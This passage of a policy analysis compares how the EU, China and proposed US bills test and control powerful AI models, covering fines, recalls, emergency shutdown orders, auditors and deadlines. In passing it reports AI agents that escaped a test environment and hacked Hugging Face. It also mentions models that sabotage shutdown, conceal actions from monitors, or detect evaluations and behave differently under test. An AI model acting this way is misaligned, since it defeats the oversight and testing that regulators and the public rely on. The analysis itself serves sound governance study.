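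The Office can next ask the developer for documents and other information under *Article 91*. Each request must give a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company can ignore a "simple" request about an AI system (a product built on a model). But Article 91 requires developers to answer requests about the models themselves, and the Commission can fine those that don't.

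Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model, after consulting the Board, to check whether its developer obeys the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run the model. It can ask for everything the developer's employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't record the test questions and train its next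 model to pass. AISI has no right to any of this, and METR's evaluators could not even query the model when they investigated OpenAI.

The Commission chooses the experts, so a developer cannot pick a lenient one. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent or qualified. The independence test may be awkward to apply in such a small field. METR, for example, worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and would presumably have to explain those arrangements.

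Under *Article 93*, if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. These are "requests" under the Act, but a developer that doesn't comply risks a fine. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. Promises like those in the White House Accord could become enforceable this way.

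Finally, under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules for models, withholds information, refuses access or fails to carry out a measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

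Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file, but not the Commission's internal papers. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or raise the fine, which makes a weak appeal risky.

Suppose the hypothetical model from the first section, which helped untrained volunteers plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, is already on sale in Europe. The panel reads a university study of it and votes for an alert. The Office asks for the developer's own tests, finds them inadequate, and has its experts repeat the comparison. The developer then offers to block the model from helping with the procedure, and the Commission makes that promise binding. The public can use the model throughout. If the developer later removes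 the block, the Commission can start again and impose a fine.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest European law comes to requiring approval before release, but developers can still release a model unless officials intervene. A developer that had followed every rule would also have a good defence, even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

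### What the Commission has used since August

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the Commission about that summer's hacking incidents, before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

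The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents developers and says it saw the Office's approach at first hand, so the earlier date is probably right. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. Much of this first round of enforcement was therefore about copyright and transparency, not dangerous abilities.

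On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. The Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Office can make little use of its power to inspect a model's weights until it has a safe place to store them and enough people to examine them.

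In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. Bot Mutiny's summary of it, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says that the Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

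The Act's strongest remedies concern models on the market, so they would probably be difficult to apply to the OpenAI agents, which escaped from a test environment. A recall has no effect on a model that a company runs only on its own computers. However, the developer's duty to reduce systemic risk would mean little if it began only at release, and the requirement to notify the Commission of a model still in development suggests that the duty begins earlier.

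The Commission was still asking questions in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter suggests that the Commission had not publicly taken any of these further steps. No public account from the autumn mentions an alert from the panel either.

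Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and its caution is partly justified. The Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and adds formal powers where talks fall short. Detailed answers will also help evaluators decide what to test. But the Office can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for every answer, and the incidents happened in July. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under the Act, the company first decides whether to market the system, and the Commission can only respond.

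### The value of signing the code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign. According to the Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

The code's safety chapter expects signatories, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, as well as testing the models themselves. A signatory that brings in evaluators gets two legal benefits. It has a recognised way of showing that it has assessed its model properly, and if the Commission later fines it, Article 101 requires the Commission to take its commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

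Neither benefit fully protects a developer. The Commission can evaluate a model again after an outside evaluator has approved it. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and because Article 101 gives no formula for a discount, nobody can say in advance how much its signature would reduce the fine. If a signatory promised outside evaluations and then skipped them, the promise might count against it.

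Connecticut also rewards companies that volunteer for verification, by letting them cite a good result in a civil case. The European benefit comes from making commitments, so it gives a developer less reason to look for a lenient evaluator. But it depends on someone checking that the company has kept those commitments. The open letter criticizes the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to verify their test results and use of computing power. The August questions about outside evaluations were a start, although they too relied on the developers' answers.

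### China's test before launch

China has regulated generative AI services for the public, such as chatbots and image generators, since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the public. Chinese officials revise their procedures and standards, so the details that follow may differ from the official texts in force.

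The company does most of the testing itself, or hires a firm to do it. It sends the provincial branch of the CAC a report on the results, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the service, then pass the application to the national office. If officials find a problem, the company has to fix it and try again, and the service stays closed to the public in the meantime. A company that launches without filing risks an order to suspend the service.

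Filing works as a licence rather than a notification, because a company cannot launch its service until the CAC accepts the filing. An app that uses another company's approved model can go through a simpler local registration. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 contains the pass marks. It was based on a technical document from February 2024. The table shows the main marks, applied to the smallest sample the standard allows.

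| What the assessor samples | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 900 acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 285 refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | No more than 15 refused |
| Training data that people check by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,840 acceptable |

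A chatbot must give at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to pass the first test. If assessors pick the questions at random, chance will rarely decide the result for a chatbot whose true rate is two percentage points above or below that threshold. One at 92 per cent will pass about 99 times in 100, and one at 88 per cent will pass about three times in 100. The third test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

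The 90 per cent mark counts all bad answers equally. If 25 of the 1,000 questions concern one risk, the chatbot could fail all 25 and still pass, as long as it failed no more than 75 of the others. This may be tolerable for insults or misleading advertising, where one more bad answer does little harm, but it would be a poor rule for instructions on making a biological weapon, because one set of correct instructions could be enough.

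The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight risks and concerns "core socialist values". It includes calls to overthrow the state, separatism and damage to the country's image, as well as terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination (nine risks), commercial misconduct (five), violations of people's rights such as privacy (seven) and unreliable answers in specialised services (two). A company must write at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, which comes to 1,130. The first group accounts for 400 of these, or 35 per cent, though some of the 400 concern violence or obscenity rather than politics. The company needs at least 2,000 questions in total and can distribute the rest as it likes.

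The pass marks do not cover the dangers for which AISI tests frontier models. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to longer-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but set no test for them. A question about bombs might appear under terrorism, but the assessor would learn only whether the chatbot refused, not how much the model could help an amateur once someone had bypassed its safeguards.

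Experts in China have also called for tests of those dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. Its two leaders are Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also chairs the EU's scientific panel. The report states that it represents no country's position, so it is evidence of what some Chinese experts and companies will publicly support, but not of what the CAC intends to require.

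### Acting before or after release

The six questions show how differently the two systems treat delay.

| Question | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | An alert, a complaint or the Commission's own decision | A company's plan to open a service to the public |
| Who must act? | The developer, once the Commission chooses to use its powers | The company, which must test and file |
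| By when? | The date in each request; no date for finishing an evaluation | Before launch |
| What if nobody acts? | The public can go on using the model | The service stays closed |
| What is the sanction? | A fine, restriction, withdrawal or recall | A refused filing, or an order to suspend the service |
| Who can appeal? | The developer, in the EU's Court of Justice | The company, in principle, under general administrative law |

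In Europe, delay leaves the public less protected. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the Commission sent its first formal questions in late August, and it was asking for more details in November. In China, delay hurts the company, which may lose customers to a competitor whose filing went through sooner, and the public has to wait for a service that may be harmless. Requiring a filing before release therefore gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, whereas a developer under the European system may be content with a slow one.

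The burden also falls on different companies. The Chinese test applies to hundreds of services, including many that pose no unusual danger. The Commission can concentrate on a few developers, although each may have to give more access to its systems than a Chinese applicant does. Preparing for such an inspection is expensive and will be harder for smaller developers.

Officials who wait until after release have more evidence, because they can learn from customers, whistleblowers and actual incidents. An assessor before launch has only the company's documents and a set of prepared questions, and a company that knows what kind of question to expect can tune its chatbot to pass. Even a strict test before launch would miss what happens later. Brundage and colleagues recommend regular deep assessments of things that change slowly, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. The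 Commission could use its powers this way, and Chinese officials can also order changes to a service after it has launched.

But some mistakes can't be corrected after release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a recall won't bring the copies back. Nor can anyone take back knowledge that a model has already given to someone planning an attack. For these dangers, requiring a model to pass an assessment before release has a clear advantage, provided the assessment measures the right thing. China's pre-release assessment mostly tests what a chatbot will say. The European rules do cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the Commission has not yet reported evaluating a model for any of them.

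European developers can contest a decision much more easily than Chinese ones. They can read the preliminary findings, answer them in writing and go to a court that can change the fine the Commission set. These rights slow the process down, although the Commission can impose interim measures in an emergency. A Chinese company can in theory seek a review of the CAC's decision, but it has good reason to fix the problem quietly because it will need the same officials' approval for its next service. The Chinese authorities don't publish the reasons for their decision on each filing, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a service was delayed because it was unsafe or politically unwelcome.

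The World Internet Conference recommends choosing between the two approaches according to the harm. It favors a quick response to harms that occur often and spread fast, and tests before deployment for irreversible harms. A country that followed this advice would have much narrower testing requirements before deployment than China's, covering only a few models and dangers, and would use powers like the Commission's for everything else. In the United States, the House bill of November 2026 would also require a review before release, but only for powerful models.

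## Bills that would tie a model's release to a federal assessment

No US federal law requires an AI developer to submit a model for government testing before releasing it. Since 2025, members of Congress have introduced at least four bills to oversee powerful models. Two would require federal testing before release, and the other two rely on private audits or emergency orders. As of mid-November 2026, none of the four appears to have left committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

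The oldest of these bills is the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). House members introduced two more bills on 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create licensed auditors for the largest developers. It was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the government order a model to be shut down.

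The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler then introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of reviewing models before release. MeriTalk reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and that a week later Gottheimer was already talking about what the next Congress could pass.

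| Question | American AI Security Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A planned release or major update | Development of a model above 10²⁶ operations | An auditor's report, at least every six months, or an imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown |
| Who must act? | The NSA, then the developer | The developer, which must take part in tests | The developer, which must answer the auditor or obey an order | The developer, once it has an order |
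| By when? | 30 days for the review, plus 30 if needed | No date for finishing the tests | 14 days to answer; the date in an order | As soon as practicable |
| What if nobody acts? | The developer may release the model | No rule for late tests | The model stays in use | The model stays in use |
| What is the sanction? | No release until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | No release, and at least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
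| Who can appeal? | MeriTalk mentions no appeal | No procedure in the bill | The developer, to the Commerce Department and then a court | The developer, to Homeland Security |

Three other proposals were not yet bills when their backers described them: a Senate draft, a long House discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, and a text by Anthropic.

### Review by the National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer objected to President Trump's executive order on the day it came out. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the order a step in the right direction but says its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". His bill keeps the order's 30-day review and its reliance on the NSA, but makes the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the agency the model, along with information about its training, their own safety tests and their release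 plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace this review.

A developer could generally release its model only after carrying out what the NSA recommended. If the NSA reviewed the invented model from the first section, which helped untrained volunteers plan a dangerous procedure, it could recommend that the developer block such requests, and the model would stay off the market until it did. The transport accident board has never had that power over railways. The NSA, an intelligence agency, would also choose the remedy as well as report the danger, and MeriTalk mentions no requirement to consider what a remedy would cost. Someone would have to weigh that cost, and the Commerce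 Department, which would write the detailed rules, seems best placed to do it.

According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the NSA could extend a review only once. Gottheimer says the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The main evidence for his claim is that unreviewed models could be released after a missed deadline.

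### When the testers fall behind

Suppose developers submit 40 models and major updates a year, and each review takes one team 30 days. A team can complete about 12 reviews a year, so the NSA would need four teams to review them all. If it could fund only two teams, they would complete about 24 reviews, and about 16 models or updates would be released unreviewed. If every review also needed the 30-day extension, two teams would complete only about 12, and about 28 would be released unreviewed.

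Even four teams could fall behind. If ten models arrived on the same day, the teams would finish four in the first 30 days and four more in the next 30, and the developers of the last two could then release them unassessed. A developer that feared its review would therefore have a reason to submit when its competitors did. But the agency would choose which models to leave out, and the public might lose little if those were small updates to models the agency already knew.

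Under the opposite default, every model would wait until its review was finished. The same two teams would fall 16 reviews further behind each year. After one year, a newly submitted model would wait about eight months for its review to begin, and after two years, about 16 months. No unreviewed model would reach the public, but hospitals and software companies would defend themselves with old models while foreign developers sold new ones. Developers would probably become the strongest supporters of funding for the testing office, since a shortage of reviewers would delay their releases.

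A law could use both defaults. Updates that showed no new dangerous ability in a quick screening could go ahead if the NSA was late, while a model that crossed a danger threshold would have to wait. If ten of the 40 crossed it, two teams could review all ten and still have time for 14 others. Developers would then want to influence the screening more than any other step, so the agency could not leave it to them.

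Funding matters whichever default a bill sets. The AI Risk Evaluation Act provides no new funding for its tests, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the House discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI now has about $15 million. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, and it could provide much less than it authorised.

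### Deadlines in drug licensing

Drug approval is the usual model for licensing AI. An American drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mainly through trials in patients, that a new drug is safe and effective, and it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. In 1992, after years of complaints about delays, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions, but a drug still needs approval if the agency misses its date.

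Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied how deadlines affected the FDA's decisions by comparing drugs it approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals clustered just before deadlines, and drugs from those two months were more likely to have safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a severe new warning. One explanation is that reviewers facing a deadline stop pursuing their doubts.

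FDA staff replied that the data contained errors. Few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons, so moving a few from one group to the other can change the result a great deal. Carpenter and other colleagues returned to the question in 2012 and again found both the bunching and the later safety problems. But nobody assigned deadlines to drugs at random. If difficult applications pile up near the deadline because they take longer, some of these drugs would have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. The studies are a good reason to worry about rushed reviews, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much harm a deadline does.

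A deadline would put more pressure on the NSA than on the FDA. An FDA reviewer who needs another month can miss the target, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime. An NSA reviewer on the sixtieth day could either rush the assessment or allow the model's release without any recommendations. A cautious reviewer might therefore send the developer a long list of standard safeguards just to keep the model under the agency's control.

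The FDA also takes advice that does not bind it. For some difficult applications, it convenes a committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence and vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency departed from its committees' advice in about a fifth of cases between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter. The votes still matter because the FDA has to decide on the application and will face questions if it goes against them. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment's reports were seldom tied to a pending decision. An AI regulator could use outside experts in the same way as the FDA and leave the final decision to an official whom Congress can question.

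### Compulsory tests with no pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that failed to comply could not release a covered model outside the company. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

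The bill attaches no consequence to a bad result. The department would give the developer a formal report on the model's risks and recommend ways to contain them, but a developer that had taken part could then release the model unchanged. The bill also doesn't make clear whether taking part means completing the tests or only supplying what the department requests. In the first case, a slow department could delay a release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for results. In the second, the developer might release the model while testers were still working.

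Chemical Facility Security News calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly become active regulation. Its sponsors plainly had further regulation in mind, since the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. The department would also have to prepare options, including nationalisation, in case AI seemed likely to exceed human abilities across most fields and escape human control. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

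This order of events is useful because Congress could base the pass mark on how several models had performed instead of guessing at one in advance. But the bill does not require Congress to debate the plan or vote on it. After the seventh year, developers might have supplied hundreds of test results for a licensing system that still did not exist.

### Auditors who cannot insist

The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft from June 2026, would have the Commerce Department oversee independent verification organisations, the private auditors that several states have begun to recognise. It would also override state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint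 that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act turns part of that draft into a bill (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers over audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Unlike the draft, it sets no three-year limit on that ban. Illinois' audit requirement would probably be among the rules it blocks.

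A "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed auditor to assess its safety measures continuously, including those for models it uses only internally. Suppose the auditor reports on 1 March that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak. The auditor sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot keep it from the department. By 15 March the developer must say what it has done or intends to do about each recommendation. The auditor then has a week to judge whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send Commerce the auditor's opinion and publish the report with sensitive passages removed.

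If the auditor considers the plan inadequate, the model can remain on sale. The bill fines a developer that fails to reply, but does not expressly require it to make corrections. It also requires Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Commerce might interpret that phrase broadly and require developers to obey the auditor. However, the only licences in the bill belong to the auditors, so a developer could argue that the phrase refers to them.

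The bill does more to keep auditors strict than the state laws do. An auditor loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the auditor a reason to report problems, even though the developer pays its fees. But the auditor may also protect itself by recommending every precaution it can think of, which would make its important recommendations harder to pick out. People harmed by a model could sue its auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

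The bill's standard is vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A model that speeds up cancer research could therefore pass with more risk than one that writes advertisements. Two competent auditors could agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether it passes, because one values the research more. In England, NICE has a published threshold for that kind of judgement, and elected ministers now have a say in it. The bill would leave private auditors to decide how to weigh benefits against risk, unless Commerce's rules settled that.

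The duty to hire an auditor also depends on how quickly the government acts. It would begin up to a year after Commerce first licenses an auditor that can take on a client. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. A department that opposed the law could delay the audits indefinitely by never licensing anyone.

### Emergency orders and the courts

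The FRONTIER Act's strongest power, which is separate from its audits, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict any frontier model, even one in internal use, on finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A model poses such a risk if it could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An auditor who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

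The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that would last 45 days at most. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. To keep the model restricted for longer, the Secretary would have to publish a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Congress would receive every order within three days.

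A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless it had a constitutional claim. A company could therefore lose several weeks of sales to an order that a judge later found baseless. Under Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, as Baker Botts describes it, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. This proposal, from a company that is itself a developer, would protect developers much better but leave the public exposed while lawyers prepared the case. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours, so the difference in speed may be smaller than it looks.

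Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the talks. The talks also covered a general duty on developers to design against catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. The draft's backers include John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that would handle the bill, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks.

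The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to restrict or shut down their AI models in an emergency. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the technical ability to carry out these orders, because the government would have no direct means of shutting down a model. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Grounds for an order include a model concealing its actions from monitors, and unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by making the company disable one ability.

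This bill would not require an assessment or delay a release. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He is probably right about fast attacks, since the department would first have to establish what had happened and consult two other agencies. But the company could use the same controls without waiting for an order, which may be the bill's main benefit. Like a European recall, a shutdown order would not affect copies of published weights.

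The FRONTIER Act would also forbid any other official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's procedure. If the act had been in force in June 2026, the Commerce Department might not have been able to use export controls against Anthropic's models. But the ban depends on the government's stated reason, so an administration could avoid it by citing foreign policy or trade.

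### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* goes further than any of these bills. It describes a scheme for the largest AI projects with two gates, one before a developer begins a large training run and another before it releases the model, followed by continued monitoring. A gate before training is attractive because thieves could steal a finished model, or the company could use it internally, before its release. But at that stage there is no model to test. The regulator could examine the developer's security and its plans for stopping the run, but would have to predict the model's abilities from those of earlier ones.

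In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, who led the study of drug deadlines, and Carson Ezell argue that a simple version of drug licensing would fit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, because developers keep changing a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. Harm can also spread well beyond the people who chose to use the product, and several companies may share responsibility for it. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, and expect better tests and experience with lighter rules to solve some of these problems.

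The bills already show how hard it is to define the product. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after a "substantial" modification. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar phrase for its disclosure rules and gives Commerce 180 days to define it. If the definition is broad, testers will spend most of their time on minor updates, but if it is narrow, a developer could avoid review by splitting one large change into several small ones. A regulator could discourage this by comparing each version with the last one it reviewed rather than with the version immediately before it.

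Drug licensing also relies on trials in the kind of patients who will take the drug. A general-purpose model has no comparable group, since the same model may answer a child's homework question and search a bank's software for flaws. Approval would make more sense for particular dangers than for the model as a whole. The NSA's proposed review is limited to particular dangers, so hospitals and employers should not take its approval to mean that the model is safe for their purposes.

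### Objections to licensing

**The tests may not be good enough to decide who can sell a product.** Many existing rules set no pass mark, and some tests soon become too easy. Thierer adds that a government standard can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies do what the law requires and stop competing to do better. This is a strong argument against fixing one test score in a statute, but a weaker one against a review that looks for a few severe dangers and lets officials change the tests. A company can also still advertise that its model is safer than the law requires.

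Hawley and Blumenthal propose a period of compulsory testing without a pass mark, which would also show how much results vary between testers. If two teams examine the same model and only one finds it dangerous, it is too early to base a ban on either result.

**Models may behave differently under test.** Some recent models can detect an evaluation, so a model that refuses every dangerous request from testers may comply when a customer makes the same request. This makes a good result less reliable than a bad one. A model that has completed a dangerous task in a test can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong approach. The AI Risk Evaluation Act calls for blind evaluations and for attacks at least as strong as those expected outside the laboratory. These would help, but a regulator would still need incident reports and the power to reopen its decision after release.

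**A check before release can come too late.** OpenAI had not released the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the American AI Security Act would not have required a review of a model at that stage. The FRONTIER Act covers more of this danger because its audits and emergency orders extend to internal use. It would also require large developers to send Commerce summaries of the internal risks about every three months. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in testing from the time they start training a covered model, but its ban applies only to release outside the company.

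**Licences can protect the companies that already have them.** A 60-day wait hurts a start-up with one product more than a company with a dozen. Established companies can also afford staff who know how to prepare an application. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by setting duties in tiers, with the strictest applying to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

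Those tiers require a developer to meet both a spending and a revenue condition, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would fall outside even the middle tier, which requires $50 million in revenue. It would not need a safety framework or any audit, although it might have the most dangerous model in the country. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it. A threshold based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory without burdening small companies.

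**An administration could use the power against its enemies.** The abuses that the Center for American Progress fears under the current secret rules, such as delaying one developer's model to help a rival, could also occur under a licensing law. Written reasons, fixed dates and a court that can see the evidence make such abuses harder. The FRONTIER Act provides all three, but it would also let the Commerce Secretary overrule the department's head of AI security after consulting them. The bill would be better if it also made any disagreement between the two public. The NSA is a further problem because it collects foreign intelligence by breaking into computers and might want a capable hacking model for itself. Both dangers remain if Congress does nothing, since officials restricted models in 2026 without a licensing law.

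**Stopping a release may violate freedom of speech.** American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech before it occurs. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is similar, and that requiring a licence to publish them is therefore unconstitutional. The government would reply that it wants to control what the model can do, not any idea it expresses. That argument is probably stronger for a model that carries out cyberattacks than for one that explains chemistry, and stronger for a paid online service than for published weights.

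Even if a court treated a release as speech, the ruling could depend on the bill's procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide within a short, fixed time and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court itself rather than leave the distributor to sue. Anthropic's draft fits that rule well because the government has to convince a judge. The American AI Security Act at least has a short deadline, after which the developer may go ahead. The AI Risk Evaluation Act sets no time limit on its tests, so it would be the hardest of the three to defend if the Energy Department made a developer wait for them.

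## Making public money depend on assessments: pathogen research and AI

A government that has no licensing law can still refuse to pay for something until it has seen an assessment. Since 2017 the United States has done this with research that could make viruses more dangerous. Congress has not banned such research, but most universities that might do it want federal grants, so the funding condition still affects them. Under NICE's funding mandate, by contrast, a favourable assessment obliges the health service to pay.

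### The 2014 pause and the Gryphon study

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger traits, often so that scientists can learn which mutations would make a natural virus more dangerous. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. In 2014 several federal laboratories had safety lapses. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed. Researchers also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room at the Food and Drug Administration.

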